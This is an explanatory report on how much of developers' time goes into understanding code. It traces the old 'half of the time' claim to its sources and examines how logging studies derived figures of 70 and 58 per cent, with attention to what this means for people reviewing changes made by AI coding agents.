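# How much of developers' time goes into understanding existing code, and what that means for reviewing AI agents' changes

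## What understanding code involves, and where the "half of the time" figure came from

Program comprehension means learning about a software system by reading its code and documents and by watching how it behaves. Developers have to do this before they can fix an error, add a feature or reuse part of a program elsewhere, and software engineers have repeated for decades that it takes about half of a developer's time. Two later studies logged what developers did at their computers and found figures of about 58 and 70 per cent. The question matters more now that AI systems write code, because a person reviewing that code starts without the knowledge they would have gained by writing it.

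A codebase is all the source code behind a piece of software, often thousands of files that many people have written over many years. Developers mostly work on it in an integrated development environment (IDE), a program for reading, editing, running and debugging code. Much of their work is maintenance, which means correcting, adapting and extending existing software. They usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues examine before the team merges it into the codebase. This examination is called code review, and the reviewer works largely from a diff, a display of the lines that the change adds and removes. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs tests with little step-by-step direction, and its work can also reach a reviewer as a pull request.

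*Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) reviewed some fifty years of theory and noted that hardly any experiment on the subject defines comprehension. Researchers set a task and treat comprehension as whatever the task tests. Wyrich defines it as a person's "intentional act and degree of accomplishment" in working out what source code means, which covers what the code does, what it ought to do and what its author intended. (This definition is for source code alone; program comprehension also includes documents and running programs.) All the figures in this section measure time spent on the act, not the degree of accomplishment, so a developer who spends an hour on a file and misreads it adds as much to the total as one who spends an hour and understands it.

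### A bug with a one-word fix

Ko, Aung and Myers (2005), in *Eliciting Design Requirements for Maintenance-Oriented IDEs*, gave ten programmers Paint, a drawing program with 503 lines of Java in nine files, along with a list of complaints and requests from imaginary users. One complaint was that users could not select yellow. Paint mixes colours from red, green and blue sliders. When a slider moved, the code used the green slider's value for both green and blue, so a user who set red and green to full and blue to zero got white instead of yellow. Fixing the bug requires replacing one reference to the green slider with a reference to the blue one.

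All ten programmers fixed the bug, in ten minutes on average, and very little of that can have been typing. They had never seen the code, and the complaint described a symptom without saying where the fault was. The pencil might have been drawing in the wrong colour, or the canvas might have been repainting strokes badly. Half of the programmers first opened PencilPaint, the file that draws pencil strokes, which was a sensible guess from its name. The fault was in PaintWindow, which had a vaguer name. Nothing in PencilPaint needed to change, but a developer had to read some of it to find that out. The fault was also hard to see in PaintWindow, because the incorrect mention of the green slider was past the right-hand edge of the editor window. Three programmers overlooked it three times each on average, and each spent about six minutes on needless debugging as a result.

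A diff of this fix would show one line removed and one added. Whether the new line is correct depends on the sliders and on the code that turns three numbers into a colour, and the diff might not show either.

Paint is small enough that a patient reader could get through all of its code. For *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers about how people understand much larger systems. An expert can trace every path through a single function, the smallest named unit of code, and predict what it will return. Nobody can do that for a large system, where functions sit inside classes, classes inside packages and packages inside subsystems, and control passes between all of these while the program runs. People who know such a system well know its structure and main flows, but they treat many of its parts as black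 boxes, relying on what a part does without having read how it does it. Levy and Feitelson conclude that understanding a system is a separate activity from understanding code, and that some of what a developer must learn, such as the reasons for a design, isn't in the code.

### Three sources for "half"

In *Quantifying Program Comprehension with Interaction Data*, Minelli, Mocci and colleagues (2014) cited three old works for the claim that understanding code takes about half of developers' time: a 1979 book by Zelkowitz, Shaw and Gannon, a study by Fjeldstad and Hamlen, and a 1989 article by Corbi. They called the claim an "urban legend" and complained that statements about the importance of comprehension often lack empirical evidence. The three works support rather different claims.

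Minelli and colleagues cite the 1979 book *Principles of Software Engineering and Design* for the estimate that comprehension takes more than half of the time spent on maintenance. Glamorous Toolkit's online essay *Developers spend most of their time figuring systems out*, which also traces the claim, cites a different figure from the same book, 67 per cent for maintenance as a whole, and notes that the book gives no source for it. Zelkowitz's *Perspectives on Software Engineering*, published a year before the book, gives a similar split, with development taking 25 to 33 per cent of the effort over a system's life and maintenance taking the rest. Its discussion of maintenance covers customers who change their minds, errors that testing missed and the difficulty of keeping several versions of a program in step, but gives no figure for understanding code. If later writers had the 67 per cent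 in mind, they treated a share for maintenance as a share for comprehension.

*Program Comprehension* (Rugaber, 1995) reports Fjeldstad and Hamlen's finding that comprehension took 47 per cent of the time spent on enhancement tasks and 62 per cent of the time spent on corrections. They counted reading documentation, scanning source code and understanding the change to be made as comprehension. The higher figure for corrections is consistent with how the ten minutes were spent on the yellow bug. Rugaber doesn't explain how they collected the times, but he makes clear that the percentages apply only to time spent on actual enhancement and correction tasks, which excludes meetings and work on new software. Minelli and colleagues cite the same study without this restriction, saying that comprehension occupies "half the time of developers".

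Corbi's article, "Program Understanding: Challenge for the 1990s", appeared in the *IBM Systems Journal*. A wiki page, *Program Understanding*, gives his figure as "up to 50%" of maintenance effort. People have since quoted this maximum as a typical value.

*Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019), a later paper, describes hard data on the proportion of time spent on comprehension as scarce and reports some from 34 changes for which the researchers had timed both comprehension and the whole job. The median share was 50 per cent, but it varied widely from one change to the next. Half is therefore a reasonable middle value for a single maintenance change, but it is a poor guide to any particular one and does not directly measure how much of a developer's working week goes into understanding code.

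### From maintenance to all work

To get a figure for all work, Minelli and colleagues combined two estimates. Comprehension takes half of maintenance or a little more, and maintenance accounts for 55 to 95 per cent of the total cost of a software system. Multiplying the two, they put the weight of comprehension at 30 to 50 per cent overall. (With exactly one half, the products are 27.5 and 47.5 per cent.)

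The calculation multiplies a share of time by a share of cost. The half is a share of maintenance time, but the 55 to 95 per cent is maintenance's share of cost, which can include machines, licences and the salaries of people who never open the code. The calculation needs maintenance's share of time instead. *The State of Software Maintenance* (Schneidewind, 1987) cites a survey of 487 organisations by Lientz and Swanson in which staff who worked on applications spent about half of their time on maintenance. Half of that is about 25 per cent, which is below the published range. Rugaber estimates that maintenance takes 50 to 75 per cent of resources and time. Combining his estimate with Fjeldstad and Hamlen's 47 and 62 per cent gives a range of about 24 to 47 per cent.

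The multiplication also errs in the other direction, because it counts no comprehension outside maintenance, though people building new software have to read code too. None of these sources gives the size of that omission. The 30 to 50 per cent is therefore a rough guess about a system's lifetime costs, not a measured baseline, and comparing it with the later 58 and 70 per cent doesn't show that the share has risen.

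Writers have continued to confuse different quantities. Glamorous Toolkit compares the 67 per cent for maintenance in 1979 with the 58 per cent for comprehension in 2018 and concludes that not much has changed in four decades, although the two numbers are shares of different things. Ko, Aung and Myers wrote in 2005 that 60 to 90 per cent of development costs involve reading and navigating code during maintenance, a range that looks much like the usual estimates for maintenance itself. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, reports that developers spend 52 to 70 per cent of their time understanding existing code before they modify it. Earlier versions of this claim did not include the word "before", and developers mix reading and editing throughout a task, as the Paint experiment also found.

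### The 35 per cent spent on navigation

Minelli and colleagues also cite a figure of 35 per cent for the time developers spend navigating a system. It comes from the Paint experiment, which Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) reported again at greater length in *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*. The original figure also measures navigation rather than understanding, as it covers time spent on "the mechanics of navigation within and between source files".

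The ten developers, all students, were the most experienced Java users among 31 recruits. They had 70 minutes to fix three bugs and add two features in code that had no comments or documentation. About every three minutes, an alert interrupted them with a multiplication problem, to imitate colleagues asking for help. Their screens were recorded, and two researchers went through the videos together and wrote down 2,870 actions with their start and stop times.

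The navigation counted in the 35 per cent took 19 minutes per developer. Developers spent about ten of those minutes scrolling through a file to find a place in it, and five finding the right file among truncated tabs and long lists. They spent most of the rest getting back to code they had left moments before. Ko and colleagues added up this time because they regarded some of it as overhead that a better IDE could remove.

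They also published a breakdown by activity. Reading code took about a fifth of the time, editing another fifth, searching for text and following connections in the code a quarter, and testing a tenth. Reading the documentation of Java's libraries took 6 per cent. They did not compute a share for comprehension, and such a share would depend heavily on the definition. Reading code and documentation took about a quarter of the time, but adding searching and following connections brings the total to about half. The two main logging studies count navigation separately from comprehension, so their percentages correspond to the narrower definition, yet they are far higher.

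The percentage also depends on which total the time is divided by. According to the 2006 article, developers spent 25 minutes, or about 36 per cent of their time, inspecting code that was irrelevant to the task. Ko and colleagues' 2005 report on the same experiment gives the same 25 minutes as 46 per cent. Both figures are correct, because the lower one is a share of the full 70 minutes and the higher one excludes time spent on interruptions, which averaged 22 per cent.

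### Why researchers turned to logs

Watching developers this closely had only recently become practical. *A Retrospective on How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Information About Code*, by Ko, Myers and colleagues, describes an influential 1982 debugging study that had people read programs of 75 to 150 lines on paper, with meaningless symbols in place of names, and then tested which fragments they recognised. An observer learns little from watching someone read a printout, but in an IDE they can see each search and change of file on the screen.

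However, the two researchers needed three to four hours to transcribe each 70-minute screen video by hand, on top of about 40 hours they had already spent viewing the material together. At that rate, nobody could follow dozens of developers through weeks of ordinary work, and a laboratory session with a toy program is no substitute for observing it. Ko and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for large systems or for people who already know the code they maintain.

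By then other researchers had built tools that automatically record a developer's actions inside the IDE, and had used the records to recommend relevant files, for instance, or to predict which part of a program a developer would change next. Minelli and colleagues were struck that claims about comprehension still relied on decades-old estimates when such detailed data existed, so they set out to test the claims with it. One of their tools, DFlow, recorded 175 sessions, with more than 110,000 events, from seven developers doing their normal jobs in a Smalltalk IDE. A second tool, PLog, recorded 15 sessions from master's students working in Java.

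Automatic recording needs no transcriber or laboratory, but it captures only what a developer does with the keyboard and mouse, such as opening a file or changing a line, so it mostly misses reading. Minelli and colleagues therefore counted the time left over between recorded actions as understanding, when the developer was "seemingly 'doing nothing'" in front of the code. Ko and colleagues had done something similar by eye, generally counting time as reading when they could see no other action on the screen.

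## How a log of keystrokes and mouse movements becomes a comprehension share

A log of a developer's actions mostly misses reading, so any figure for comprehension depends on rules that researchers apply to the log afterwards. The rules behind the 70 per cent figure come from *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, 2015), which developed the 2014 study's idea of treating the time between actions as understanding. *Measuring program comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) adapted the same rules and arrived at 58 per cent. Both teams group actions into short bursts, label each burst, and count most of the time between bursts as comprehension.

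### From events to sprees

Minelli and colleagues used a new version of DFlow, their recorder for the Smalltalk IDE Pharo. The old version recorded only window changes and programming actions, such as opening a class or adding a method. The new one also recorded every keystroke, click, scroll and mouse movement to the millisecond. It recorded about 6,850 events in an average session, of which the old version would have recorded only about 370.

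Xia and colleagues used ActivitySpace, which records activity at the level of the Windows operating system and so can cover a developer's work in web browsers and document editors as well as the IDE. It records the program and window for each event and, for a mouse click, also which button, list or panel the developer clicked.

An event has no duration, so both teams measure time by joining neighbouring events into sprees. A spree continues as long as each event follows the previous one within the reaction time, which both teams set at one second. Someone typing a line of code leaves only fractions of a second between keystrokes, so the whole line usually forms one spree. When more than a second passes without an event, the spree ends, and both teams assume the developer has stopped acting and started thinking.

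Minelli and colleagues take the one-second threshold from psychology, where the "psychological refractory period" is a short time in which people respond more slowly to a second stimulus because they are still processing the first. They put its length at 0.15 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the person and the task, and chose one second as a compromise. This is some reason to end a burst of typing after a one-second pause, but it isn't evidence of what the developer does for the next half a minute. People also think about code while they type, and both tools count that time as editing, which makes the comprehension share too low.

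A spree can also end without a pause. DFlow closes it when the developer activates another window or takes an action such as saving a method or starting a search. In Minelli and colleagues' data, DFlow's rules reduced five million events to 174,366 sprees. ActivitySpace first cuts the log wherever the developer changes application, then wherever they change window or panel, and finally at gaps of more than a second.

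### Labelling the sprees

DFlow labels a spree mainly by the programming action it contains. A spree counts as navigation if the developer opens a class or method, and as editing if they change code. Most other typing in the code window also counts as editing. Moving and resizing windows has its own category.

Two kinds of spree count as comprehension. One is inspection, in which the developer examines the data inside a running program. The other is mouse drift, in which the developer moves the mouse without clicking. Minelli and colleagues included drift because they had watched screen recordings of several sessions and found that developers often move the pointer along the code as they read it.

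ActivitySpace covers more applications and needs more rules, which it applies in a fixed order. It looks at the window first. Activity in the console, where a program prints its output, is comprehension, while activity in the list of project files or on a search engine's page is navigation. If the window doesn't settle the matter, ActivitySpace labels the individual events:

- Ordinary keystrokes are editing.
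- Clicks on tabs, links and scroll bars are navigation, and clicks elsewhere are comprehension.
- Keyboard shortcuts count according to their function, so the one for searching is navigation and the one for stepping through a running program is comprehension.

The label of each spree then depends on its events. A spree with only mouse movement and mouse-wheel scrolling is labeled comprehension. If more than half of its events are editing, it is labeled editing. Otherwise, it is labeled navigation if it has more navigation events than comprehension events, and comprehension if not.

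The line between navigation and comprehension is somewhat arbitrary. These rules count scrolling through a file with the mouse wheel as comprehension, but clicking on the scroll bar as navigation. In the Paint experiment, Ko and colleagues counted scrolling to find a place in a file as navigation. Xia and colleagues are inconsistent about the Eclipse shortcut that shows a file's outline, which they count as comprehension in their diagram of the rules and as navigation in their example. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether navigation is part of comprehension, and suggest that readers who think it is can add the two figures.

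### Adding the pauses

The last step is to add the pauses to the comprehension sprees:

**comprehension time = comprehension sprees + pauses longer than the reaction time**

Dividing this by the total recorded time gives the comprehension share.

Both teams also set an upper limit of five minutes on the pauses they count as reading code, since a developer may have left the desk. Xia and colleagues based this limit on observation and interviews, which suggested that longer pauses are usually breaks or chats with coworkers. The tools differ in how they treat these longer pauses and work outside the IDE.

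| | DFlow | ActivitySpace |
|---|---|---|
| Where it records | Inside the Pharo IDE | IDEs, web browsers and document editors on Windows |
| Pauses of 1 second to 5 minutes | Comprehension, if the developer is in the IDE | Comprehension, in any of these applications |
| Pauses of 5 minutes to 1 hour | Discarded | Not comprehension, but still part of working time |
| Pauses of more than 1 hour | Discarded | Discarded |
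| Reading a web page about programming | Time outside the IDE | Mostly comprehension |

DFlow records when a developer leaves the IDE but not where they go, so it puts programming documentation and social media in the same category. If they stay away for more than five minutes, it discards that time. ActivitySpace records the titles of web pages, and Xia and colleagues used keywords to remove pages about topics such as news, shopping and games.

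### A worked example

Suppose that a developer spends one minute in an IDE as follows:

| What the developer does | Seconds | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Types code | 8 | Editing |
| Pauses | 12 | Comprehension |
| Moves the mouse without clicking | 4 | Comprehension |
| Selects another file | 2 | Navigation |
| Pauses | 30 | Comprehension |
| Types code | 4 | Editing |

Comprehension takes 12 + 4 + 30 = 46 seconds, or 77 per cent of the minute. Editing takes 20 per cent and navigation 3 per cent.

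If the developer spent the 30-second pause looking at a phone, the log and the 77 per cent figure would be the same. But the developer would have worked for only 30 seconds and spent at most 16 of them, or 53 per cent, on comprehension.

If they spent the 30 seconds reading documentation in a web browser instead, ActivitySpace would still report 77 per cent. DFlow would report 16 seconds out of 60, or 27 per cent, because it counts time outside the IDE in the total but not as comprehension.

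The five-minute limit can have an even larger effect. If the long pause lasted 4 minutes and 50 seconds, both tools would count all of it as comprehension, and the share would be 96 per cent. If it lasted six minutes, DFlow would discard it, and the share would be 53 per cent. ActivitySpace would count the six minutes as working time but not as comprehension, and the share would be about 4 per cent. One pause matters much less in a recording of many hours, but neither team reports how long the pauses were, so it is hard to know how much of the recorded time was in pauses close to the limit.

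### How much depends on the pauses

Pauses, when DFlow recorded nothing, account for 65.5 of the 69.9 percentage points that Minelli and colleagues attribute to comprehension. Mouse drift accounts for 3.5 points and inspection for 0.9, so only about 4 points come from logged actions. Xia and colleagues do not report pauses separately from comprehension sprees.

Minelli and colleagues say that counting pauses as comprehension is "an explicit assumption" and concede that a programmer might be checking a phone. They point out that developers also spend time reading documentation outside the IDE, which DFlow doesn't count as comprehension. They believe the two errors compensate for each other, but say they still need to check their interpretation against other evidence.

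The second error can't be very large. Time outside the IDE averages 7.9 per cent of the total, so even if developers spent all of it reading documentation, it would add only 7.9 points to comprehension. The first error could be much larger, as it concerns 65.5 points.

Phone checks would have to be very common to overturn the general result, because time spent on them should be subtracted from the total as well as from comprehension. If a quarter of the pause time were unrelated to work, removing it would lower comprehension's share from 70 to about 64 per cent. If half were unrelated, the share would fall to about 55 per cent.

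Other kinds of work during the pauses would be a bigger problem, because that time stays in the total. Minelli and colleagues describe what happens after the reaction time as "reflecting, planning", and count all of it as understanding. But planning what to write next is different from learning how the existing system works. A developer might also be waiting for tests to finish or, today, for a coding agent. If half the pause time went on planning or waiting, the comprehension share would be about 37 per cent.

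Di Rosa, Mocci and D'Ambros warn in *Visualizing Interaction Data Inside & Outside the IDE to Characterize Developer Productivity* (2020) that researchers can misclassify development time if they don't know what developers do outside the IDE, since a developer who leaves it may be consulting documentation or talking to a colleague about the task. Their tool, Ferax, records which application is in use and which websites the developer visits. This would distinguish reading documentation from browsing social media on the computer, but it wouldn't detect phone use.

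### Changing the reaction time

Minelli and colleagues say, without giving figures, that varying the reaction time from 0.15 to 1.5 seconds did not affect their findings. This is surprising at the lower end, because someone who types 60 words a minute leaves about 0.2 seconds between keystrokes. With a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, the method would count much of their typing as comprehension.

Xia and colleagues cite this claim as a reason for choosing one second, but they also tested five values themselves and published the results in an appendix:

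| Reaction time (seconds) | Comprehension | Navigation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 17.0% | 78.1% |
| 0.8 | 59.2% | 21.4% | 80.5% |
| 1.0 | 58.9% | 24.8% | 83.7% |
| 1.2 | 56.8% | 25.9% | 82.6% |
| 1.5 | 53.0% | 31.3% | 84.3% |

The share of time counted as comprehension falls as the reaction time rises, because short pauses that used to count as thinking become part of the sprees around them. Many of those sprees are navigation, so navigation's share nearly doubles.

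Xia and colleagues conclude that the choice does not affect their findings, since comprehension takes more than half of the time at every setting. That is fair if the finding is "more than half", but the share varies by 8 points across those settings, so any calculation that uses 58 per cent is approximate.

The row for one second, the setting that the main study used, also doesn't match the main result. It gives 58.9 per cent for comprehension instead of 57.6. Its navigation and editing figures are identical to those for one of the study's seven projects, so the row may contain a copying mistake.

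None of this tests the long pauses. In the worked example, the two pauses last 12 and 30 seconds, so any reaction time from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds gives the same 46 seconds of comprehension. Changing the five-minute limit would be a more informative test, but neither team reports trying it.

### Checking the labels with developers

To check ActivitySpace, Xia and colleagues recorded two developers for four working hours each, using both ActivitySpace and screen video. They then used their own method to split the log into sprees, matched the sprees to the video, and went through the video with the developers, who said what they had been doing.

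ActivitySpace and the manual labels gave almost identical results. For one developer, the comprehension share was 58.26 per cent from ActivitySpace and 58.31 per cent from the manual labels. For the other, the figures were 62.38 and 62.30 per cent. The largest difference in any category was 0.23 percentage points.

A difference of 0.05 percentage points over four hours is about seven seconds, and two people who separately timed a developer's reading would be unlikely to agree so closely. The procedure probably explains much of the agreement. The tool had already divided the developers' time into 2,840 and 1,643 sprees, and the developers only marked where one activity ended and the next began instead of judging each spree. Xia and colleagues write that they "confirm the categories" with the developers, but they don't say whether the developers could see the tool's labels while doing this.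 The comparison is also between totals, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

More importantly, the check was about sprees, and Xia and colleagues don't describe a separate check of the pauses between them. A screen video would not have helped much with the pauses, because the screen looks the same whether the developer is reading it or looking at a phone. The developers would have had to remember what they were doing. The check is therefore some evidence that ActivitySpace labels visible actions sensibly, but very weak evidence that pauses are comprehension.

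Largely the same team ran a more demanding test of labelling in *Inference of development activities from interaction with uninstrumented applications* (Bao, Xing and colleagues, 2018), using ActivitySpace to record ten developers for a week. Two of the researchers then separately labelled each of about 50,000 actions as coding, debugging, testing, navigation, web browsing or documentation. The labelling and the checks with developers took about 80 hours.

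The two researchers' agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They disagreed mostly about where one activity ended and the next began, which the two developers in Xia and colleagues' check also had to judge.

After settling their disagreements, Bao and colleagues compared the human labels with those from a set of hand-written rules. The rules were right for 57.8 per cent of actions overall, and the average for individual developers ranged from 39 to 74 per cent. A machine-learning model that also used the actions before and after each one got 72.8 per cent right. Bao and colleagues explain that a single action or application is often not enough to identify an activity. For example, a developer in a web browser could be searching for an answer, reading a specification or testing a web application.

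These scores suggest that labelling developers' activity is much harder than the near-perfect match in the two-developer check implies. They are not error rates for the 58 per cent figure, because comprehension was not one of the six labels, the rules were different, and the scores count actions, whereas Xia and colleagues compared total times.

### Eye tracking and other checks

An eye tracker can show whether a developer is looking at the code during a pause. In *Tracing Software Developers' Eyes and Interactions for Change Tasks*, Kevic, Walters and colleagues (2015) used one alongside Mylyn, an add-on for the Eclipse IDE that logs which pieces of code a developer selects or edits. They gave 12 professionals and 10 students an hour to work on three real bugs in JabRef, a reference manager with about 38,000 lines of code.

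The eye tracker captured substantially different information from the log. For instance, developers looked at only a few lines of the methods (functions that belong to a class) they worked with, whereas such logs usually record only which method or file they used. Kevic and colleagues also point out that these logs don't record how long developers spend reading a piece of code or when they look away from the screen. Minelli and colleagues had to guess both with their pause rule. But Kevic and colleagues were studying how developers move through code, and did not use the eye tracker to work out how much of the pause time was reading.

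Brain imaging has not settled the question either. Kevic and colleagues mention researchers who used it to identify patterns of brain activity during small comprehension tasks, and Minelli and colleagues cite a study that predicted task difficulty using an eye tracker and skin and brain sensors. This research examined controlled tasks rather than the pauses in a log of ordinary work.

Even the actions in a log can be wrong. Soh, Drioul and colleagues (2015), in *Noises in Interaction Traces Data and their Impact on Previous Research Studies*, compared Mylyn's logs with a second set of data. The logs missed about 6 per cent of the time developers spent on a task, and about 28 per cent of the edits they recorded were false. DFlow and ActivitySpace record different events, so their error rates could be higher or lower.

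More recent work tries to infer comprehension from what developers do instead of from when they stop. Schröer and Koschke (2024), in *Recording and Interpreting Developer Behaviour in Programming Tasks*, analysed 51 recordings of people working on JabRef. They score certain patterns, such as going back and forth between recently visited files, as signs that a developer's understanding is improving. They warn that a developer who keeps taking sensible steps but still can't find the right change can also score high. They call the inferred states "presumed" and were still running a study to validate them.

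Minelli and colleagues had planned to compare their results with direct observation, for example by asking developers to think aloud as they worked. Yamashita, Petrillo and colleagues (2018) later published more than 600 hours of interaction logs in *Developer Interaction Traces backed by IDE Screen Recordings from Think aloud Sessions*. Over 26 of those hours also have screen video with the developer's spoken comments. A researcher could find the pauses in the logs for the recorded hours and listen to what the developers were saying at the time.

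## What the two main logging studies found

Minelli and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both found that comprehension takes more than half of developers' time, at 70 and 58 per cent respectively. Wyrich writes that the second figure confirmed the first, but the two teams recorded comprehension in different places. All of the 70 per cent is time inside an IDE, whereas almost two thirds of the 58 per cent is time in web browsers and document editors.

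| | Minelli and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 18, including 7 professionals | 78 professionals |
| Recorded time | 197 hours | 3,148 hours |
| Comprehension | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| Navigation | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| Editing | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Moving and resizing windows | 13.8% | No separate category |
| Outside the IDE | 7.9% | Counted in the other rows |
| Other | No such category | 13.4% |

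The two studies agree closely only on the share of time spent editing. This category leaves out the pauses to think between lines, so the 5 per cent doesn't cover all the time developers spend writing code.

Much of the gap in navigation probably comes from how the two studies define it. Xia and colleagues count web searches and clicks on a window's title bar as navigation, whereas Minelli and colleagues count neither. Window handling takes up a lot of time in Pharo because each tool opens in a separate window and the windows overlap. Adding that time to Minelli and colleagues' navigation figure raises it to 17 per cent, much closer to Xia and colleagues' 24 per cent.

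Xia and colleagues don't say what their "other" category contains, but under their rules it is probably mostly pauses of more than five minutes.

### The 18 Pharo users

Minelli and colleagues recruited developers through a mailing list for people who work on Pharo. Seven professionals, nine PhD students and two master's students volunteered. They worked on their own projects, and the researchers did not know how large these were. The volunteers started and stopped DFlow themselves, so the data covers only work they chose to record. DFlow split the data into 738 sessions, which lasted 16 minutes on average.

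Three of the PhD students recorded 170 of the 197 hours, or 86 per cent. The seven professionals recorded about 19 hours between them, and one recorded less than five minutes.

The average depends even more heavily on one person. The published 69.9 per cent matches an average weighted by each developer's number of sessions, and one PhD student recorded 407 of the 738 sessions. That student's comprehension share was 75 per cent. The average for the other 17 developers is about 64 per cent.

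Other ways of averaging make less difference. Weighting the developers by hours gives 68 per cent, and counting each equally gives 69. The professionals averaged 71 per cent across their 19 hours, so there is no sign that the students raised the result, although 19 hours is too little data to rule that out.

Xia and colleagues twice wrongly give the size of this study as 700 working hours, perhaps because they mistook its 738 sessions for hours. Their own study is about 16 times as large, rather than the four or five times their figure implies.

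Minelli and colleagues also grouped neighbouring sprees into activities, such as a stretch of work in one code window, to see where the pauses fell. Pauses within an activity took 38 per cent of recorded time, and pauses between activities 28 per cent. They concluded that understanding is "not really an activity per-se" and that developers interleave it with editing and other work.

Minelli and colleagues also advise against interrupting developers, but their evidence for this is weaker. They found that sessions in which a developer left the IDE more often also contained more comprehension time, with a correlation of 0.63. However, they compared total amounts instead of shares. An hour-long session has room for more departures and more comprehension than a five-minute one, so the two would rise together even if leaving the IDE had no effect on understanding.

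### The 78 professionals

Xia and colleagues studied two Chinese outsourcing companies, Insigma Global Service and Hengtian, which write software for clients such as Alibaba, Cisco and State Street. Together, the companies had about 1,250 developers. The researchers left out people who worked at a client's site, worked under strict security rules or did not use Windows. They also left out projects that were new, nearly finished or written mainly in languages other than Java and C#. Seven projects remained, each with 300,000 to 11 million lines of code.

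These projects had 410 developers, of whom 83 agreed to let ActivitySpace record them for two weeks. Xia and colleagues later dropped five. Four had less than five hours of recordings because of meetings, travel or a move to a client's site. The fifth had 96 hours, far more than was typical, because he had just joined his project and was working long days to become familiar with it. His data would have been especially useful for judging what reviewers face when they don't know the code, although dropping an outlier is normal practice.

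The remaining 78 developers recorded about 40 hours each. The published shares are close to the averages of the developers' individual shares, so a person who recorded ten hours seems to count as much as one who recorded seventy. Averages for the seven projects range from 51.8 to 64.1 per cent.

This is much better evidence about professional work than the Pharo study, because no small group supplied most of the data and the developers were working on their employers' projects. But they were volunteers from two companies in the same line of business and the same country, and four out of five of those invited did not take part.

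### Most of the 58 per cent was outside the IDE

People who cite the 58 per cent usually leave out how Xia and colleagues divided it between applications:

| Where comprehension took place | Share of working time | Share of comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| IDE | 20.0% | 35% |
| Web browser | 27.3% | 47% |
| Document editor | 10.4% | 18% |

The two columns are easy to confuse. Wyrich, for example, writes that about 20 per cent of comprehension takes place in the IDE, but comprehension in the IDE takes up 20 per cent of working time, which is 35 per cent of all comprehension time.

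Xia and colleagues counted time in a text editor as IDE time if the developer had a source file open. They also counted browser time when a developer was viewing a web application running on their own machine, because the developer was then examining the program under development. The IDE's 20 per cent should therefore include most of the time developers spent looking at their project's code, whichever application they used.

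To find out what the browser was for, Xia and colleagues took a random sample of 3,000 from the 20,678 web pages in their data. Three people sorted the pages by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of pages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for solutions | 42.8% | Looking up an error message on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers |
| Debugging and testing | 24.3% | Opening a page of the web application to check a reported bug |
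| Project and company management | 14.2% | Submitting a monthly report |
| Learning | 8.5% | Following a programming tutorial |
| Communication | 6.5% | Reading an email about a bug |
| Other | 3.7% | Reading the news |

Some of these purposes have little to do with understanding software. If the time on each kind of page were proportional to the number of pages, management and "other" would account for about 5 of the browser's 27 points. This estimate is rough, because a developer may spend seconds on one page and half an hour on another.

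Searching for solutions is harder to classify. One developer in the study had an error in a database connection and searched for how to connect to a database in Java. The first results didn't help, but they contained the term JDBC, Java's standard database interface. He added it to his search and found an answer on the third attempt. The time he spent reading these pages counts as comprehension, but he was learning about a Java technology that isn't specific to his project.

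Other searches help developers understand the code in front of them. One interviewee said he pastes code he doesn't understand into a search engine, and estimated that he spends half of his comprehension time in the browser. The page categories don't separate this kind of search from the database example.

The time in document editors is also mixed. Xia and colleagues describe a developer who spent more than two hours on a requirements document because its rules for transferring money between funds were short and unclear. That is program comprehension, since a developer has to know what the software should do, but it isn't reading code, and the code for those rules may not have existed yet.

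### Three readings of "time spent understanding"

The same data therefore supports three different figures:

| Share of working time | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 20% | Comprehension in the IDE |
| 58% | Comprehension in the IDE, browsers and documents |
| 82% | All comprehension, plus navigation |

The 58 per cent is the right figure for program comprehension as Xia and colleagues define it. The 82 per cent is the right one if finding the relevant code counts as part of understanding it. Neither is a good estimate of the share of time developers spend understanding existing code, although *Faster but Not Wiser* cites Xia and colleagues for such an estimate.

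The 20 per cent figure for comprehension in the IDE comes closest to the time spent understanding existing code, because in the IDE a developer is mostly looking at the project's own code. It is too low in some ways, because it leaves out project documents that explain the code and web pages about the libraries the code uses. It also leaves out searching through the project and following connections between files, which is a large part of understanding unfamiliar code. Xia and colleagues don't report how much of the navigation took place in the IDE. If all of it did, comprehension and navigation there would come to 44 per cent of working time, so the true figure for finding and reading code in the IDE is between 20 and 44 per cent.

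The 20 per cent is also too high for two other reasons. It includes pauses in which the developer was planning new code or looking at a phone. It also doesn't separate existing code from code the developer wrote five minutes earlier. That matters for review because a reviewer has written none of the change. Recombining the published categories can't fix these problems. A log would have to record which lines the developer was looking at and who wrote them.

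The 20 per cent and the Pharo study's 70 per cent are shares of different totals. Minelli and colleagues recorded people who had chosen to start a programming session, and 92 per cent of the recorded time was inside the IDE. Comprehension took 76 per cent of the time in the IDE.

Xia and colleagues don't split navigation time between the IDE and other applications, so a comparable figure for their study can only be a range. If all editing took place in the IDE and their "other" category is ignored, comprehension took up 41 per cent of IDE time if all navigation was also in the IDE, and 80 per cent if none was. Developers in the two studies may therefore have behaved similarly inside the IDE, or quite differently.

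### Why some sessions took so long

Xia and colleagues also tried to find out what makes comprehension slow. They asked ten of the developers for causes, then randomly chose 200 sessions in which a developer had spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. Two of the researchers replayed each session from its screenshots and recorded events, then assigned it one or more causes. They agreed well (kappa 0.78), and a PhD student with professional experience settled the disagreements.

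| Cause | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Missing or insufficient comments | 46% |
| Having to reword a web search | 42% |
| Missing, ambiguous or incomplete documents | 40% |
| Meaningless names for classes, methods or variables | 38% |
| Very long classes or methods | 32% |
| Inconsistent coding styles | 21% |
| Rewording a search and reading many results | 21% |
| Following a chain of related classes | 19% |
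| Searching for the right document | 6% |
| Unfamiliarity with the client's business | 0% |

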